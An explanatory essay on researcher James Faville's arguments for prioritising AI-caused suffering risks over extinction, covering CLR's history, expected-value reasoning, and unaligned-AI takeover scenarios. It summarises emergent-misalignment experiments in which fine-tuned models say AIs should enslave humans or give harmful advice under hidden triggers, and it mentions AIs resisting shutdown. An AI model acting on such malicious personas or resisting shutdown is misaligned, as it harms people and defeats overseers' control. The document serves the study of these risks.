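# James Faville on suffering risks from advanced AI and how to prioritize them

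## S-risks, the Center on Long-Term Risk, and what Faville has published

James Faville researches s-risks (suffering risks), which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. Faville studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause such suffering, and prioritizes preventing it over preventing human extinction. Much of this work has been done at or in connection with the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research charity that works to reduce s-risks from advanced AI.

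S-risk is closely related to two better-known concepts. Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. Existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002, includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of what intelligent life from Earth could have become. For example, a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

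Three imagined futures show how extinction, existential catastrophe and s-risks differ. In the first, humanity dies out and leaves a universe with no animal or machine that can feel anything. This is extinction, and so an existential catastrophe, but no s-risk has come true because nobody is left to suffer. In the second, people and other minds spread across many star systems and live well, so humanity has escaped all three dangers. In the third, just as many minds exist, but most of them are in misery. An s-risk has then come true, even if humanity has survived. Most people would also call this an existential catastrophe, because the good future is gone.

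S-risks and existential risks only partly overlap, though. CLR's early work gave the example of a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. One being in ten billion is unhappy, and nearly all the good that humanity might have hoped for is there, so it would be odd to call this future an existential catastrophe. It is still an s-risk, because that depends on the amount of suffering rather than its share of the whole, and 10^25 is more than a million billion times the number of people now alive.

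### Survival, AI takeover and suffering

A civilization could avoid extinction and still treat others cruelly, though people who discuss the long-term future often treat it as a choice between extinction and utopia. Industrial technology, for example, has greatly improved human lives but also made factory farming possible. Faville wrote in a comment on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), that astronomically many animals could suffer "on farms, in the wild, and in simulations". Faville added that small groups who go on denying animals any moral concern could cause suffering on that scale if they had long enough. The comment lists conclusions from unpublished drafts, and Faville apologized in it for leaving out the arguments. But the basic point needs little argument, since a civilization that spreads through space would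 also practice its cruelties on a larger scale.

Suffering could also exist after a takeover by an unaligned AI, one whose goals are not those its developers or humanity would want it to have. In the usual story, the AI kills everyone and leaves only machinery that feels nothing. But an AI with large projects might build great numbers of worker machines, or run detailed simulations of living creatures to learn from them, and some of these might be able to suffer. If the AI's goals gave their suffering no weight, it would have no reason to avoid creating them. Natural selection is a partial precedent, since it has no aim of hurting anything but has produced vast numbers of animals that starve or are killed by predators. Such indifference could also produce happy minds, so the argument shows only that a universe without humans may still contain plenty of feeling. It is harder to say how much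 of that feeling would be bad.

Humans might also survive an AI takeover. In a long comment on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, Faville (posting as JamesFaville) discusses a speculative scheme by which an unaligned AI might spare people. Humanity might build an AI with good values in some possible worlds and fail in others. The good AI could give up resources in its own world to serve the unaligned AIs' goals, on the understanding that they let humans live in theirs. Researchers call such bargains acausal trade because the AIs never communicate, and each instead acts on its prediction of what the other would do.

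Faville guessed that humanity has a 30% chance of surviving misalignment "to a substantial extent" through some such insurance if no easier route has already saved it, and gave related schemes chances of 15% and 10%. These are rough guesses about a mechanism that nobody can test. Faville did not consider working out the insurance schemes very important, and put a higher priority on making terrible scenarios for humanity rarer than on raising the proportion of good ones.

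### The Center on Long-Term Risk

CLR began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and took its current name in March 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* page. It started as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation and became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, according to CLR's *About us* page.

The institute's original remit was broad. Gloor's *Our Mission*, a snapshot of its former mission page, describes research on how best to reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future, covering ethics, consciousness, game theory, global cooperation and AI safety. CLR now says it aims to address worst-case risks from advanced AI and currently focuses on harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. Its moral outlook has stayed much the same. CLR holds that suffering, especially extreme suffering,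 "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness", and it is committed to cooperating with people whose values differ.

In its early years the institute argued that s-risks were a neglected priority. One reason it gave was that people avoid thinking about horrors, tend to expect good things to happen, and find it easier to work towards a utopia or their own family's survival than against the misery of strange minds in a distant future. It also argued that although each scenario for astronomical suffering may sound far-fetched, only one has to occur, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen.

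The institute also thought the problem might be easier to work on than it looks. A very good future needs many things to go right together, whereas avoiding some kinds of very bad outcome might take less control. Because the institute was then the only organization focused mainly on s-risks, it expected the first useful steps to take few resources. It recommended close cooperation with people working to prevent extinction.

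The claim of neglect has held up well. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is no longer alone in the field, but it is still small. Its *Team* page names six staff researchers, and in its review of 2025 it said it hoped to raise $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). The claim that s-risks are tractable has weaker support. In the same review, CLR's staff said they were still developing frameworks for deciding when and how to intervene robustly, and still investigating how their own interventions might backfire. They were still doing this work more than a decade after the institute's founding, which suggests how hard it is to find an action that reliably makes the worst futures less likely.

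The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has changed its priorities several times. Its *Summer Update 2025* (2025) page collects its yearly plans. The plan for 2021 put cooperation and conflict between powerful AI systems first and malevolence second. In 2022 the research programmes were AI conflict, s-risk macrostrategy (the study of which large developments and interventions matter most) and a form of cooperation between distant agents who reason alike.

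### Faville's roles and writings

Faville interned at the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a separate organization that studies s-risks more broadly, and at two animal charities, then was a summer research fellow at CLR in 2022. Faville has also worked at CLR as a community associate and been a scholar at MATS, a training programme for newcomers to AI alignment research, in its stream on worlds with several powerful AIs.

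Faville's LessWrong profile now gives "independent s-risk researcher" as the current occupation, while the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists Faville as a Research Affiliate working on acausal interactions and AI conflict. These descriptions are compatible because affiliates choose their own research, while CLR provides funding and a research community (CLR, *Research Affiliates Program*). CLR launched the program in June 2026, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). Within the program, CLR is mainly interested in agential s-risks, in which a decision-maker causes the suffering on purpose.

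Faville's public writing on these subjects is scattered and fairly short. The main items are:

- *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"*, the one long essay. Faville wrote most of it in 2022 and published it in 2023 or later, since its bibliography includes a post from 2023. It concerns the "moral circle", the set of beings to which a person or a society gives moral concern. AI takeover and s-risks come in where Faville asks whose attitudes will matter most in the long run.
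- The announcement of two CLR courses, from late 2024, with Faville's replies to a reader's question.
- A LessWrong comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a post that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris published in December 2021. This comment contains Faville's main stated reason for putting s-risks ahead of other risks from AI.
- A brief LessWrong comment on "dying with dignity", the phrase that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used in 2022 for improving humanity's odds even when they look hopeless. Faville's addition is that it also matters how bad the failure would be.
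- A LessWrong comment on whether advanced AIs would threaten one another. Faville wrote it while at CLR, inviting interested readers to "reach out to us".
- The LessWrong comment on acausal insurance, and several on the EA Forum about animals, artificial sentience and digital minds.

Faville's comments and essay call for some care. The comments are quick responses to other people's posts, and Faville labels many of their judgements as guesses. The essay is more worked out, but its main subject is advocacy for animals and other neglected beings, and Faville calls several of its central steps uncertain. Both organizations supported the essay, and Faville thanks CRS for a grant and CLR for a day set aside for writing blog posts.

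### What CLR taught in 2024 and 2026

Faville posted the course announcement for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and wrote it in the first person plural, so the priorities in it are CLR's and not necessarily Faville's. CLR was replacing its earlier S-Risk Introductory Fellowship with two programmes. The CLR Foundations Course was a four-week online introduction, running from 9 December 2024 into January 2025, for people who had spent less than about ten hours talking with CLR about s-risks. The CLR S-Risk Seminars were to follow for people who had taken the course or already knew as much.

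CLR named five priority areas for the Foundations Course:

- multiagent AI safety, which deals with dangers that arise when several AI systems interact;
- AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use AI;
- epistemology, or how to reason well about questions as uncertain as these;
- risks from malevolent or fanatical actors;
- macrostrategy.

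When Faville announced the seminars, CLR had not settled on a format and was weighing a series of three to six weeks against more intensive events of a few days. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR S-Risk Seminars* page lists likely topics that closely follow the five areas, including AI governance with s-risks in mind, malevolence and fanaticism, game-theoretic ways of reducing AI conflict, and the epistemic side of s-risk reduction.

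CLR also referred readers interested in s-risks outside the five areas to the introductory fellowship at CRS, and those interested in existential risks from AI to BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. Many s-risks are also existential risks by Bostrom's definition, so CLR was using "existential risks" loosely here to mean the extinction and loss of control that most AI safety courses cover. CLR thus presented s-risks from AI as a separate subject with its own literature.

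A reader then asked whether the CRS fellowship would be enough preparation to skip the Foundations Course and go straight to the seminars. Faville said it would not, because the fellowship did not go into enough detail on some of the risks that CLR prioritizes. Faville called the two programs "pretty complementary". CLR's course would mostly discuss a few specific risks and spend little time on the overview of s-risks and the reasons for prioritizing them, which the CRS fellowship covers.

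CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering are closely related organisations that differ in emphasis. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page lists Magnus Vinding, who wrote a book defending suffering-focused ethics, and Tobias Baumann, who wrote a book on how to avoid s-risks. Baumann is also on CLR's board of trustees.

Two years later, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was running a similar course under another name, the *CLR Fundamentals Program*. Its autumn 2026 round began on 20 November and ends on 21 December, with about five hours of work a week. CLR still refers people to CRS and BlueDot, and its description of whom the course is for is mostly unchanged. The list of topics has changed more. CLR lists its recent work as the Model Personas agenda (research on the characters that language models take on), s-risk macrostrategy, safe Pareto improvements (changes to how agents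 bargain that leave every party at least as well off) and multiagent AI safety. It now puts governance, epistemology, and malevolent or fanatical actors after these, as "other relevant areas".

CLR kept all five of its 2024 areas, but it moved three of them into the background and added two specific research agendas, which now take up most of its effort. The Summer Update 2026 described two streams of research, an empirical one on model personas and a conceptual one on safe Pareto improvements, and reported that limited capacity was holding back the second. CLR had also recently decided to narrow the personas work to malevolent personas. Malevolence was a separate priority for CLR in 2021 and 2024, and the 2024 wording was about "actors". By 2026 the staff were studying it mainly as a trait that an AI model might pick up in training.

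## Why Faville puts the worst outcomes ahead of extinction

Faville's main reason for prioritizing s-risks appears in the reply to Buck Shlegeris's 2021 post on worst-case thinking. One of Shlegeris's reasons why AI safety researchers might plan for things going badly concerned where extra effort does the most good. If humanity's chance of solving alignment follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as research advances, further progress raises that chance most when the odds are even, and only slightly when the problem is nearly hopeless or nearly solved. Shlegeris concluded that it is probably better to choose a project for worlds with a 50% chance of catastrophe than one for worlds with a 1% or 99% chance.

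If the chance of success is p, a little further progress raises it in proportion to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work raises the chance of success roughly 25 times as much at even odds.

Faville objected that this comparison counts every failure as equally bad. If failure would be far worse in some worlds than in others, researchers may do more good in a world where they can change the odds less. Faville called this "the main reason I prioritise worst-case AI outcomes" over ordinary existential risk from AI. The argument has three steps:

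1. Some failures are much worse than others.
2. The value of a piece of work is the change it makes to the probability of an outcome, multiplied by how much harm that change averts.
3. A small reduction in the chance of a much worse outcome can therefore be worth more than a large reduction in the chance of a less bad one.

Anyone who compares actions by their expected results will find the first two steps hard to dispute. But the third shows only that work on s-risks can be worth more than work on preventing extinction. Whether it is depends on how much worse s-risks are than extinction and how far people can change the odds of each, and Faville's comment doesn't estimate either.

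Faville wrote that worst-case assumptions can make sense even when bad outcomes are quite rare, provided that the risk is not "Pascalian". The word comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet. In a Pascalian argument, a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous stake outweighs everything else. Most people distrust such reasoning because anyone can invent a stake large enough to win the argument. Faville did not say how small a probability must be to count as Pascalian.

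Faville's comment on "dying with dignity" applies the same idea to people who expect alignment to fail. The more pessimistic they are about winning, Faville wrote, the more they should probably focus on "losing less", for example through research on worst-case AI safety. If alignment has a 10% chance of failing, a project that lowers the chance of a failure becoming an s-risk by one percentage point lowers the overall chance of an s-risk by 0.1 points. If alignment has a 90% chance of failing, the same project lowers it by 0.9 points. On Shlegeris's curve, the returns from trying to win also diminish as the chance of winning falls below 50%.

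### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers that do not come from Faville. Let extinction have a value of 0, a good future a value of +1, and an s-risk that comes true a value of −V. One project shifts 0.001 of probability from extinction to a good future, for an expected gain of 0.001. Another shifts 0.0001 of probability from an s-risk to extinction, for an expected gain of 0.0001V. The projects are equally good when V is 10. If V is larger, the s-risk project is better, even though it shifts only a tenth as much probability.

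A choice between gambles gives V a concrete meaning. Someone whose V is 10 would be indifferent between certain extinction and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of a good future and a 1 in 11 chance of the s-risk. Someone who would choose extinction over that gamble has a V above 10.

The table shows the gain from the s-risk project as a multiple of the gain from the extinction project, which stays at 0.001 throughout.

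| Probability moved from s-risk to extinction | V = 1 | V = 10 | V = 100 | V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Severity and tractability trade off proportionally, so if s-risks turn out to be ten times harder to influence, V has to be ten times larger to make up for it. People who accept the whole argument from severity can therefore still reach opposite priorities if they disagree about tractability.

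### Why solving alignment may not be enough

The example treats work on extinction and work on s-risks as separate projects. If solving alignment prevented both, there would be little need to choose between them. Faville's clearest statement against the assumption that it would is a reply to Michael Dickens (2026), in *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures*. Dickens divided the future into three cases: artificial superintelligence (ASI, an AI far more capable than humans) is a long way off; it is close and alignment is on track; or it is close and alignment is not on track. Dickens wrote that in the second case, an aligned ASI will determine the shape of the future, so advocates should try to make it care about all sentient beings. In the third, according to Dickens, work on subjects like moral philosophy or decision theory will not be useful, and people should first try to stop ASI from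 destroying everything of value.

Faville replied the same day, 25 May 2026, with objections to all three. Against the second case, he gave the example of someone who uses an intent-aligned AI to launch a coup. Intent alignment means only that the AI tries to do what its operator wants, so an ASI that perfectly obeys a coup leader may still act against everyone else's interests.

Advanced AI could also make coups easier. Tom Davidson, who studies the subject, explained one reason in a 2025 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode 46). People who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate afterwards. Davidson's example was Ghana, which could not function well unless other parts of society went along with its rulers. With sufficiently powerful AI, rulers might replace uncooperative people with automated substitutes. This supports Faville's claim that alignment is not sufficient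 for a good future, but it does not show that a coup would lead to an s-risk, since many dictators would not want to create suffering on an astronomical scale.

In Faville's other, more speculative example, an aligned ASI from Earth meets a more powerful alien AI, which then determines the future. Earth's ASI would affect the long-term future only by influencing the alien AI's decisions.

Faville argued against the third case that people might improve an unaligned ASI's behavior without solving alignment. Research in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, could suggest ways to change such an AI so that sentient beings fare better on average. For instance, an AI with the wrong goals might still handle conflicts with other AIs less destructively. Faville said only that the research "could" do this and did not name a specific intervention.

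Dickens had placed slow, foundational research among the work suited to a distant ASI. Faville's remaining objection was that even if few years remain, automated AI researchers could do a large amount of thinking in that time. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, had already defended such research against the same worry. This matters for s-risks because much of the work on them is still conceptual. But it also gives people a reason to wait, since research is less urgent for them to do if AI will soon do it much faster.

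In the reply to Shlegeris, Faville had given a related example and then questioned it. In some worlds the chance of catastrophe may be low because intent alignment is easy. Easy alignment would also give malicious users obedient AI, so if misuse is worse than accidents, these apparently safe worlds might deserve a lot of attention. Faville added that more work on intent alignment might do harm in such worlds, where it would be better to prevent misuse directly or to develop techniques that favor widely shared values over the wishes of whoever deploys the AI. But that work could help in most other worlds, where malicious users would find it harder to exploit. Faville also said it was "definitely not apparent" that failure really is worse in the low-risk worlds, and had chosen the case because it made a good example. These doubts don't refute the general principle, but Faville doesn't fully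 endorse any example of it in the comment.

### Worst-case AI safety and its rivals

In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Tobias Baumann gives a longer defense of the research that Faville recommended to pessimists. Baumann uses "worst-case AI safety" to mean technical work meant to ensure that AI systems reliably avoid s-risks. This work aims to prevent advanced AI from creating large amounts of suffering as a means to its goals, and to keep conflicts involving AIs from escalating into very bad outcomes. Some of it is "fail-safe", meaning that it limits the damage if alignment fails, but some would also be useful in an aligned AI.

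Baumann argues that alignment and worst-case safety complement each other, and that it would be "a striking coincidence" if alignment work were also the most effective way to reduce s-risks. A reader disputed this by comparing alignment to a search engine, which uses the same algorithms for unrelated queries. A general method for giving an AI goals might likewise serve any goal, including the avoidance of suffering. The reply was that developers will in practice align AI with human values or an economic aim, so although the method might be general, somebody would still have to use it to avoid suffering.

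Others agree that alignment is not enough but draw a different conclusion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, and they describe a wide range of challenges this would bring. Someone who takes that view might work on improving the futures in which humanity survives, whether or not they contain astronomical suffering.

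In the worked example, if humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a project of this kind raises the average value of surviving futures by 0.001, the gain is 0.0008. The s-risk project matches that when V is 8. The two aims also overlap, because preventing an s-risk in a future where humanity survives makes that future better. They differ over futures that are mediocre rather than terrible, and over s-risks that follow human extinction.

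### Are s-risks too unlikely or too hard to influence?

A critic could accept everything so far but object that s-risks are too improbable. The worked example fits a 10% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of an s-risk, with each project removing a hundredth of the risk it targets. Suppose instead that the chance of an s-risk is 0.1% and the same effort removes only a thousandth of it. The s-risk project then lowers the probability of an s-risk by one in a million, and the projects tie only if V is 1,000. None of these probabilities is small enough to be obviously Pascalian, but many people would doubt that any future is a thousand times as bad as a good one is good.

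Rare events can become likely if they have enough chances to happen, and Faville made this point about AI takeover. If progress in AI slows but developers keep training new systems, each with a tiny chance of being able to seize control, eventually one will be able to. If that chance is one in a thousand, for example, the chance that at least one of a thousand systems could seize control is about 63%.

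This helps the case for s-risks less than it might seem to, because repetition makes both extinction and s-risks more likely and leaves the ratio between them about the same. If systems that would kill everyone are a hundred times as common as those that would cause an s-risk, developers will probably come across a lethal one first, which would end the search.

Baumann shares CLR's early view that avoiding specific bad outcomes may be easier than securing a very good one. Baumann also expects worst-case safety to stay neglected. Companies have a commercial reason to build AI that does what its users want, but nobody makes money from precautions against s-risks.

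Baumann says the hard part of AI safety may be getting any reliable guarantee about an advanced AI's behavior, in which case the less ambitious goal would save little effort. S-risks are also hard to reduce because they would occur after advanced AI arrives, so researchers have to predict what such systems will do in a world the systems have already transformed. One answer is to focus on the AI's goals and decision-making habits, since an agent tends to keep its goals as its surroundings change. Researchers would then not have to forecast those surroundings in detail, though they would still need to know which goals and habits are dangerous.

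*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, an essay edited in March 2026, challenges a wider class of projects, those on problems that would remain even after alignment was solved. It argues that researchers should justify their assumption that direct research is the right response, especially if little time is left. Its alternatives include pausing frontier AI development, building roughly human-level AI assistants to work on these problems first, and steering development so that an autonomous ASI is more likely to solve them itself. A pause could reduce both extinction risk and s-risks, and its supporters wouldn't need to settle on a value for V. This is a strong objection to making specialized research the main response to s-risks, although somebody would still have to study them during a pause.

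### How much worse is suffering than happiness is good?

V depends on both ethics and facts about the future. Baumann calls the choice between alignment and worst-case safety "mainly a normative question". Supporters of suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that prioritize preventing suffering, especially severe suffering, will tend to favor worst-case safety, and people who place great value on reaching a utopia will tend to favor alignment.

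At one extreme, some people think that creating happy beings has no value. On this view, a good future is no better than an empty one, apart from the harm extinction would do to the people who die in it, and almost any chance of reducing an s-risk would outweigh the gain from adding future happy lives. At the other extreme is the view that happiness and suffering of equal intensity cancel out. If the s-risk would involve as many beings as the good future, and they would be as miserable as the others would have been happy, V is 1. The s-risk project in the example would then achieve only a tenth as much as the other project.

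V may be well below 1 on this symmetrical view, because an s-risk need not fill the universe. On this view, the mostly happy future in CLR's early example of an s-risk would be almost as good as a future without suffering. The argument from severity is therefore strongest for the worst s-risks, and it depends on their probability, which is lower than that of s-risks in general.

People with no special concern for suffering can also have reasons for a high V. Much of what humans value, such as freedom, friendship and contact with reality, must be combined in complicated ways. Extreme pain is simpler to produce, and a terrible future could repeat it endlessly. But future minds may differ greatly from ours, and intense happiness might be just as easy to produce in some of them. If so, the good future would be better than today's humans can easily imagine, and V would fall back towards 1.

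Moral uncertainty does not settle the matter either. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a view on which V is 1 and a view on which V is 1,000. If a good future is worth +1 on both views, the average V is about 500. If the s-risk is worth −1 on both, a good future is worth 1 on the first view and 0.001 on the second, or about 0.5 on average, so V, the ratio of the s-risk's badness to the good future's value, is only about 2. In the worked example, the same uncertainty supports opposite decisions depending on which outcome is used as the unit. This is a version of the two-envelopes problem.

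Faville's argument can work without a suffering-focused ethics, but only if the worst outcomes are likely enough and tractable enough to prevent. With such an ethics, it would work even if they were much less likely and much harder to prevent. Faville gives no moral theory in the comment, and no figure for how suffering compares with happiness.

### Are the long-run effects too uncertain?

So far the calculations have assumed that people can tell whether a project makes s-risks more or less likely. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, denies that they can. DiGiovanni is a researcher at CLR but writes in a personal capacity. The argument has three premises:

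- To prefer one action to another for the good of all beings, a person needs grounds for thinking that its total consequences are better in expectation.
- If the person's understanding of those consequences is too coarse, there are no such grounds, and the two actions are incomparable.
- Our understanding of any action's consequences across the whole future is in fact that coarse, partly because many important possibilities have never occurred to us.

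DiGiovanni concludes that concern for the total good does not justify preferring any action to any other. One reason is that past discoveries have reversed earlier conclusions. For example, someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might want to speed up ASI so that it could prevent other disasters.

In the worked example, suppose reasonable estimates of the s-risk project's effect range from lowering the probability by 0.0003 to raising it by 0.0002. With V at 10, the result lies between a gain of 0.003 and a loss of 0.002. With V at 100, both figures are ten times larger, but it is still unclear whether the project does good or harm.

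A common reply is that the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which way the effects lean is no evidence that they balance exactly, and that each newly discovered consideration should change our view of the ones we have not yet discovered. Robi Rahman, a commenter, responded that such information would be good news, because people could use it to correct their estimates. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions and does not determine how to combine them.

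The main disagreement is over whether people should act on a best guess when their evidence does not determine one. Critics say they should, since everyone has to choose something, and that forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions. DiGiovanni accepts that people have to choose but doubts that forecasting skill carries over to the effects of superintelligence or space colonization. DiGiovanni also thinks that focusing on value lock-in, to shape the future just before it becomes fixed, does not solve the problem, because people cannot control their influence on such events precisely enough.

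If DiGiovanni is right, the cases for preventing extinction and preventing s-risks both fail, so the objection gives no reason to switch from one to the other. People could still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion. Those who think it legitimate to set aside effects they cannot assess should arguably work on problems where the results are clearer and come sooner.

*A case for ignoring unawareness*, written in reply to DiGiovanni, defends ignoring the problem of unawareness on practical grounds and giving more weight to simple, robust arguments than to intricate ones. The argument from severity is simple enough to do well by that standard, but the case for a particular project may be too intricate. For example, someone who studies decision theory to make an unaligned AI less dangerous has to assume that the research will reach the AI's developers, that it will change the AI's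 behavior, and that the change won't make matters worse.

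## How an AI's values could cause astronomical suffering

Agential s-risks involve suffering that is caused deliberately, while incidental s-risks involve suffering that is a by-product of some other goal. Similarly, farmers who cage hens want cheap eggs and don't wish to hurt the birds. In *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"*, Faville calls agential s-risks "much more concerning" but doesn't spell out why.

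The most likely reason for ranking agential s-risks first is the intensity of the suffering. An AI that is indifferent to suffering creates only as much as its projects involve, while an AI whose goal is to cause suffering would look for the worst kind and create as much of it as it could. Brian Tomasik, who writes about such risks on the website Reducing Suffering, expects incidental suffering to be far less dense for this reason. Agential s-risks may also be much less likely, since few goals include hurting anyone, so the case for ranking them first depends on their severity.

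### When alignment largely fails

If an unaligned AI takes over, its values will not come directly from its developers, but Faville thinks their design choices could still affect how much suffering it causes. Some affect how the AI bargains with rivals, and therefore the risk of conflict between AIs. Others affect the simulations the AI runs inside its own computations.

One proposal for keeping an AI from resisting shutdown is to give it, whenever someone interrupts it, the reward it would have earned by continuing. To estimate that reward, a powerful AI might simulate what would have happened without the interruption. If the simulation were detailed enough for its inhabitants to be sentient, they could suffer. Faville does not consider this case a large worry in itself, because it depends on exactly how developers build the system. But it does show that a method for making an AI safer for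 humans can create its own risk of suffering.

Other failures would give an AI values close to the intended ones but disastrously wrong. The simplest is a sign error. Suppose developers build an AI to maximize a formula V that captures everything humans value and gives better worlds higher scores. If a bug turned V into −V, the AI would seek the world with the lowest V score, which is the worst world by human values. A reversed paperclip maximizer would be much less dangerous in this respect, because its goal contains no description of what people dread.

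*Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, discusses a possible patch in which developers add a decoy to the formula, such as a certain string of characters on a piece of paper, and score it as the worst possible outcome. If the formula's sign were flipped, the AI would then fill the universe with harmless paper. But the patch would probably fail, because a capable AI would see that nobody has a reason to write the string except that the formula mentions it, and would leave the decoy out of any successor it built. The article's preferred solution is for early AI systems to carry out limited tasks and never contain a full account of human values, especially of fates worse than death. One commenter doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they want to avoid.

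Tomasik explains why even a tiny chance of a sign flip could matter to people who want to reduce suffering. If the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain, an AI that cares about suffering can remove at most that millionth, while a reversed one would create a million times as much. On these numbers, giving an AI this concern does more harm than good if the chance of a flip is above one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and reaches no overall verdict. A commenter in the discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* replied that people already look for sign errors in explicit formulas. Current language models also have no single formula for human values that a bug could reverse.

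An AI's values could also cause astronomical suffering through a near miss, in which alignment almost succeeds. Faville imagines an AI with the goal of "helping humans" that learns a slightly wrong idea of help, in which the person helped must start out badly off. If the AI maximizes the number of helpful acts and has not learned that harm counts against its goal, it needs a steady supply of people in distress and may create them itself. Faville says we might greatly prefer an empty world to the one this AI would create, even though its idea of help is very close to the ordinary one. The AI would cause distress deliberately, but only as a means, so the case is not clearly either an agential or an incidental s-risk.

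Partial progress on alignment could also be worse than none because it could lead to a near miss. The risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries to give an AI human values, and zero if they succeed perfectly, so it peaks in between. Tomasik does not claim that near misses are the worst failures overall, because an AI that had absorbed most human values might at least avoid torture, whereas a paperclip maximizer would have no objection to simulating agony if that were useful.

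Faville's last example is the Waluigi effect, a conjecture that Cleo Nardo described in 2023 and named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. *Paper Review* defines it as the idea that training a language model to have a good property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of the chatbot. In theory, a detailed picture of a kind character needs only one change to become a detailed picture of a cruel one. If developers had made a chatbot kind to animals and its opposite then seized power, that AI could be particularly hostile to animals. Faville added that this would happen only if the effect really does produce inverted values.

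### What experiments on emergent misalignment show

Researchers have since tested a similar effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In the 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans described how a team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer simple coding requests with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. When the team then asked the model for its thoughts on humans and AIs, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code that the user had asked for, which suggests that the apparent ill will mattered more than the flaws.

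Two findings count against reading this as a Waluigi flip, though it looks like one. If the flip came from training a model to be good, models without that training should be less prone to it. Evans's team found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, became more misaligned than models trained as assistants when it tested both the same way. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that the effect was stronger in models that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

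A better-supported explanation is that the model changes which character it plays. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of people from their training text, and developers then train them to play a helpful assistant. A kind assistant would be unlikely to slip flaws into a beginner's code, but a malicious one might, so training a model to do this pushes it towards malice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that researchers can confine the misbehaviour to the narrow domain by adding a constraint to the training, but that general misalignment fits the training data better and is more stable.

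There is also evidence from inside the models, where *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) found patterns of activity that correspond to misaligned characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports that, across four open-weight models, adjusting a single such pattern could make aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and bring misaligned models back almost to normal. Malice can thus be one internal adjustment away from good behavior. Arbital's article warns about this kind of closeness, although here researchers made the adjustment on purpose.

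The malicious character is less unified than this account suggests. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained one model separately on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned description, although they also gave many harmful answers.

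Some of the change may simply be damage to the model. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o originally gave the most extreme ratings 19% of the time. Training on insecure code raised this to 73%, but training on secure code also raised it to 48%. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly in the same role.

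None of these experiments tested Faville's example, in which an AI comes to hate exactly what its developers taught it to love. The closest evidence suggests that an AI might lose such a value rather than reverse it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, this advantage had disappeared, but the model had not become cruel.

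But malice can be hard to detect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that common remedies reduce or eliminate emergent misalignment on existing tests, but that it can still appear in particular contexts. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Evans described a model trained on recipes that were harmful if they contained seafood and normal otherwise. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

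### CLR's research on malicious personas

One of the researchers on the conditional misalignment study works at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), whose empirical research now centers on such characters, or personas. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* loosely defines a persona as a collection of correlated tendencies. CLR used to focus on measuring traits that might lead an AI to cause suffering in a conflict. It now wants to understand and steer how such traits arise, and it also considers motives outside conflict, such as sadism, spite and a desire to punish. If an AI ends up misaligned, CLR would rather it be indifferent to people than malicious. This matches Faville's ranking of agential above incidental s-risks.

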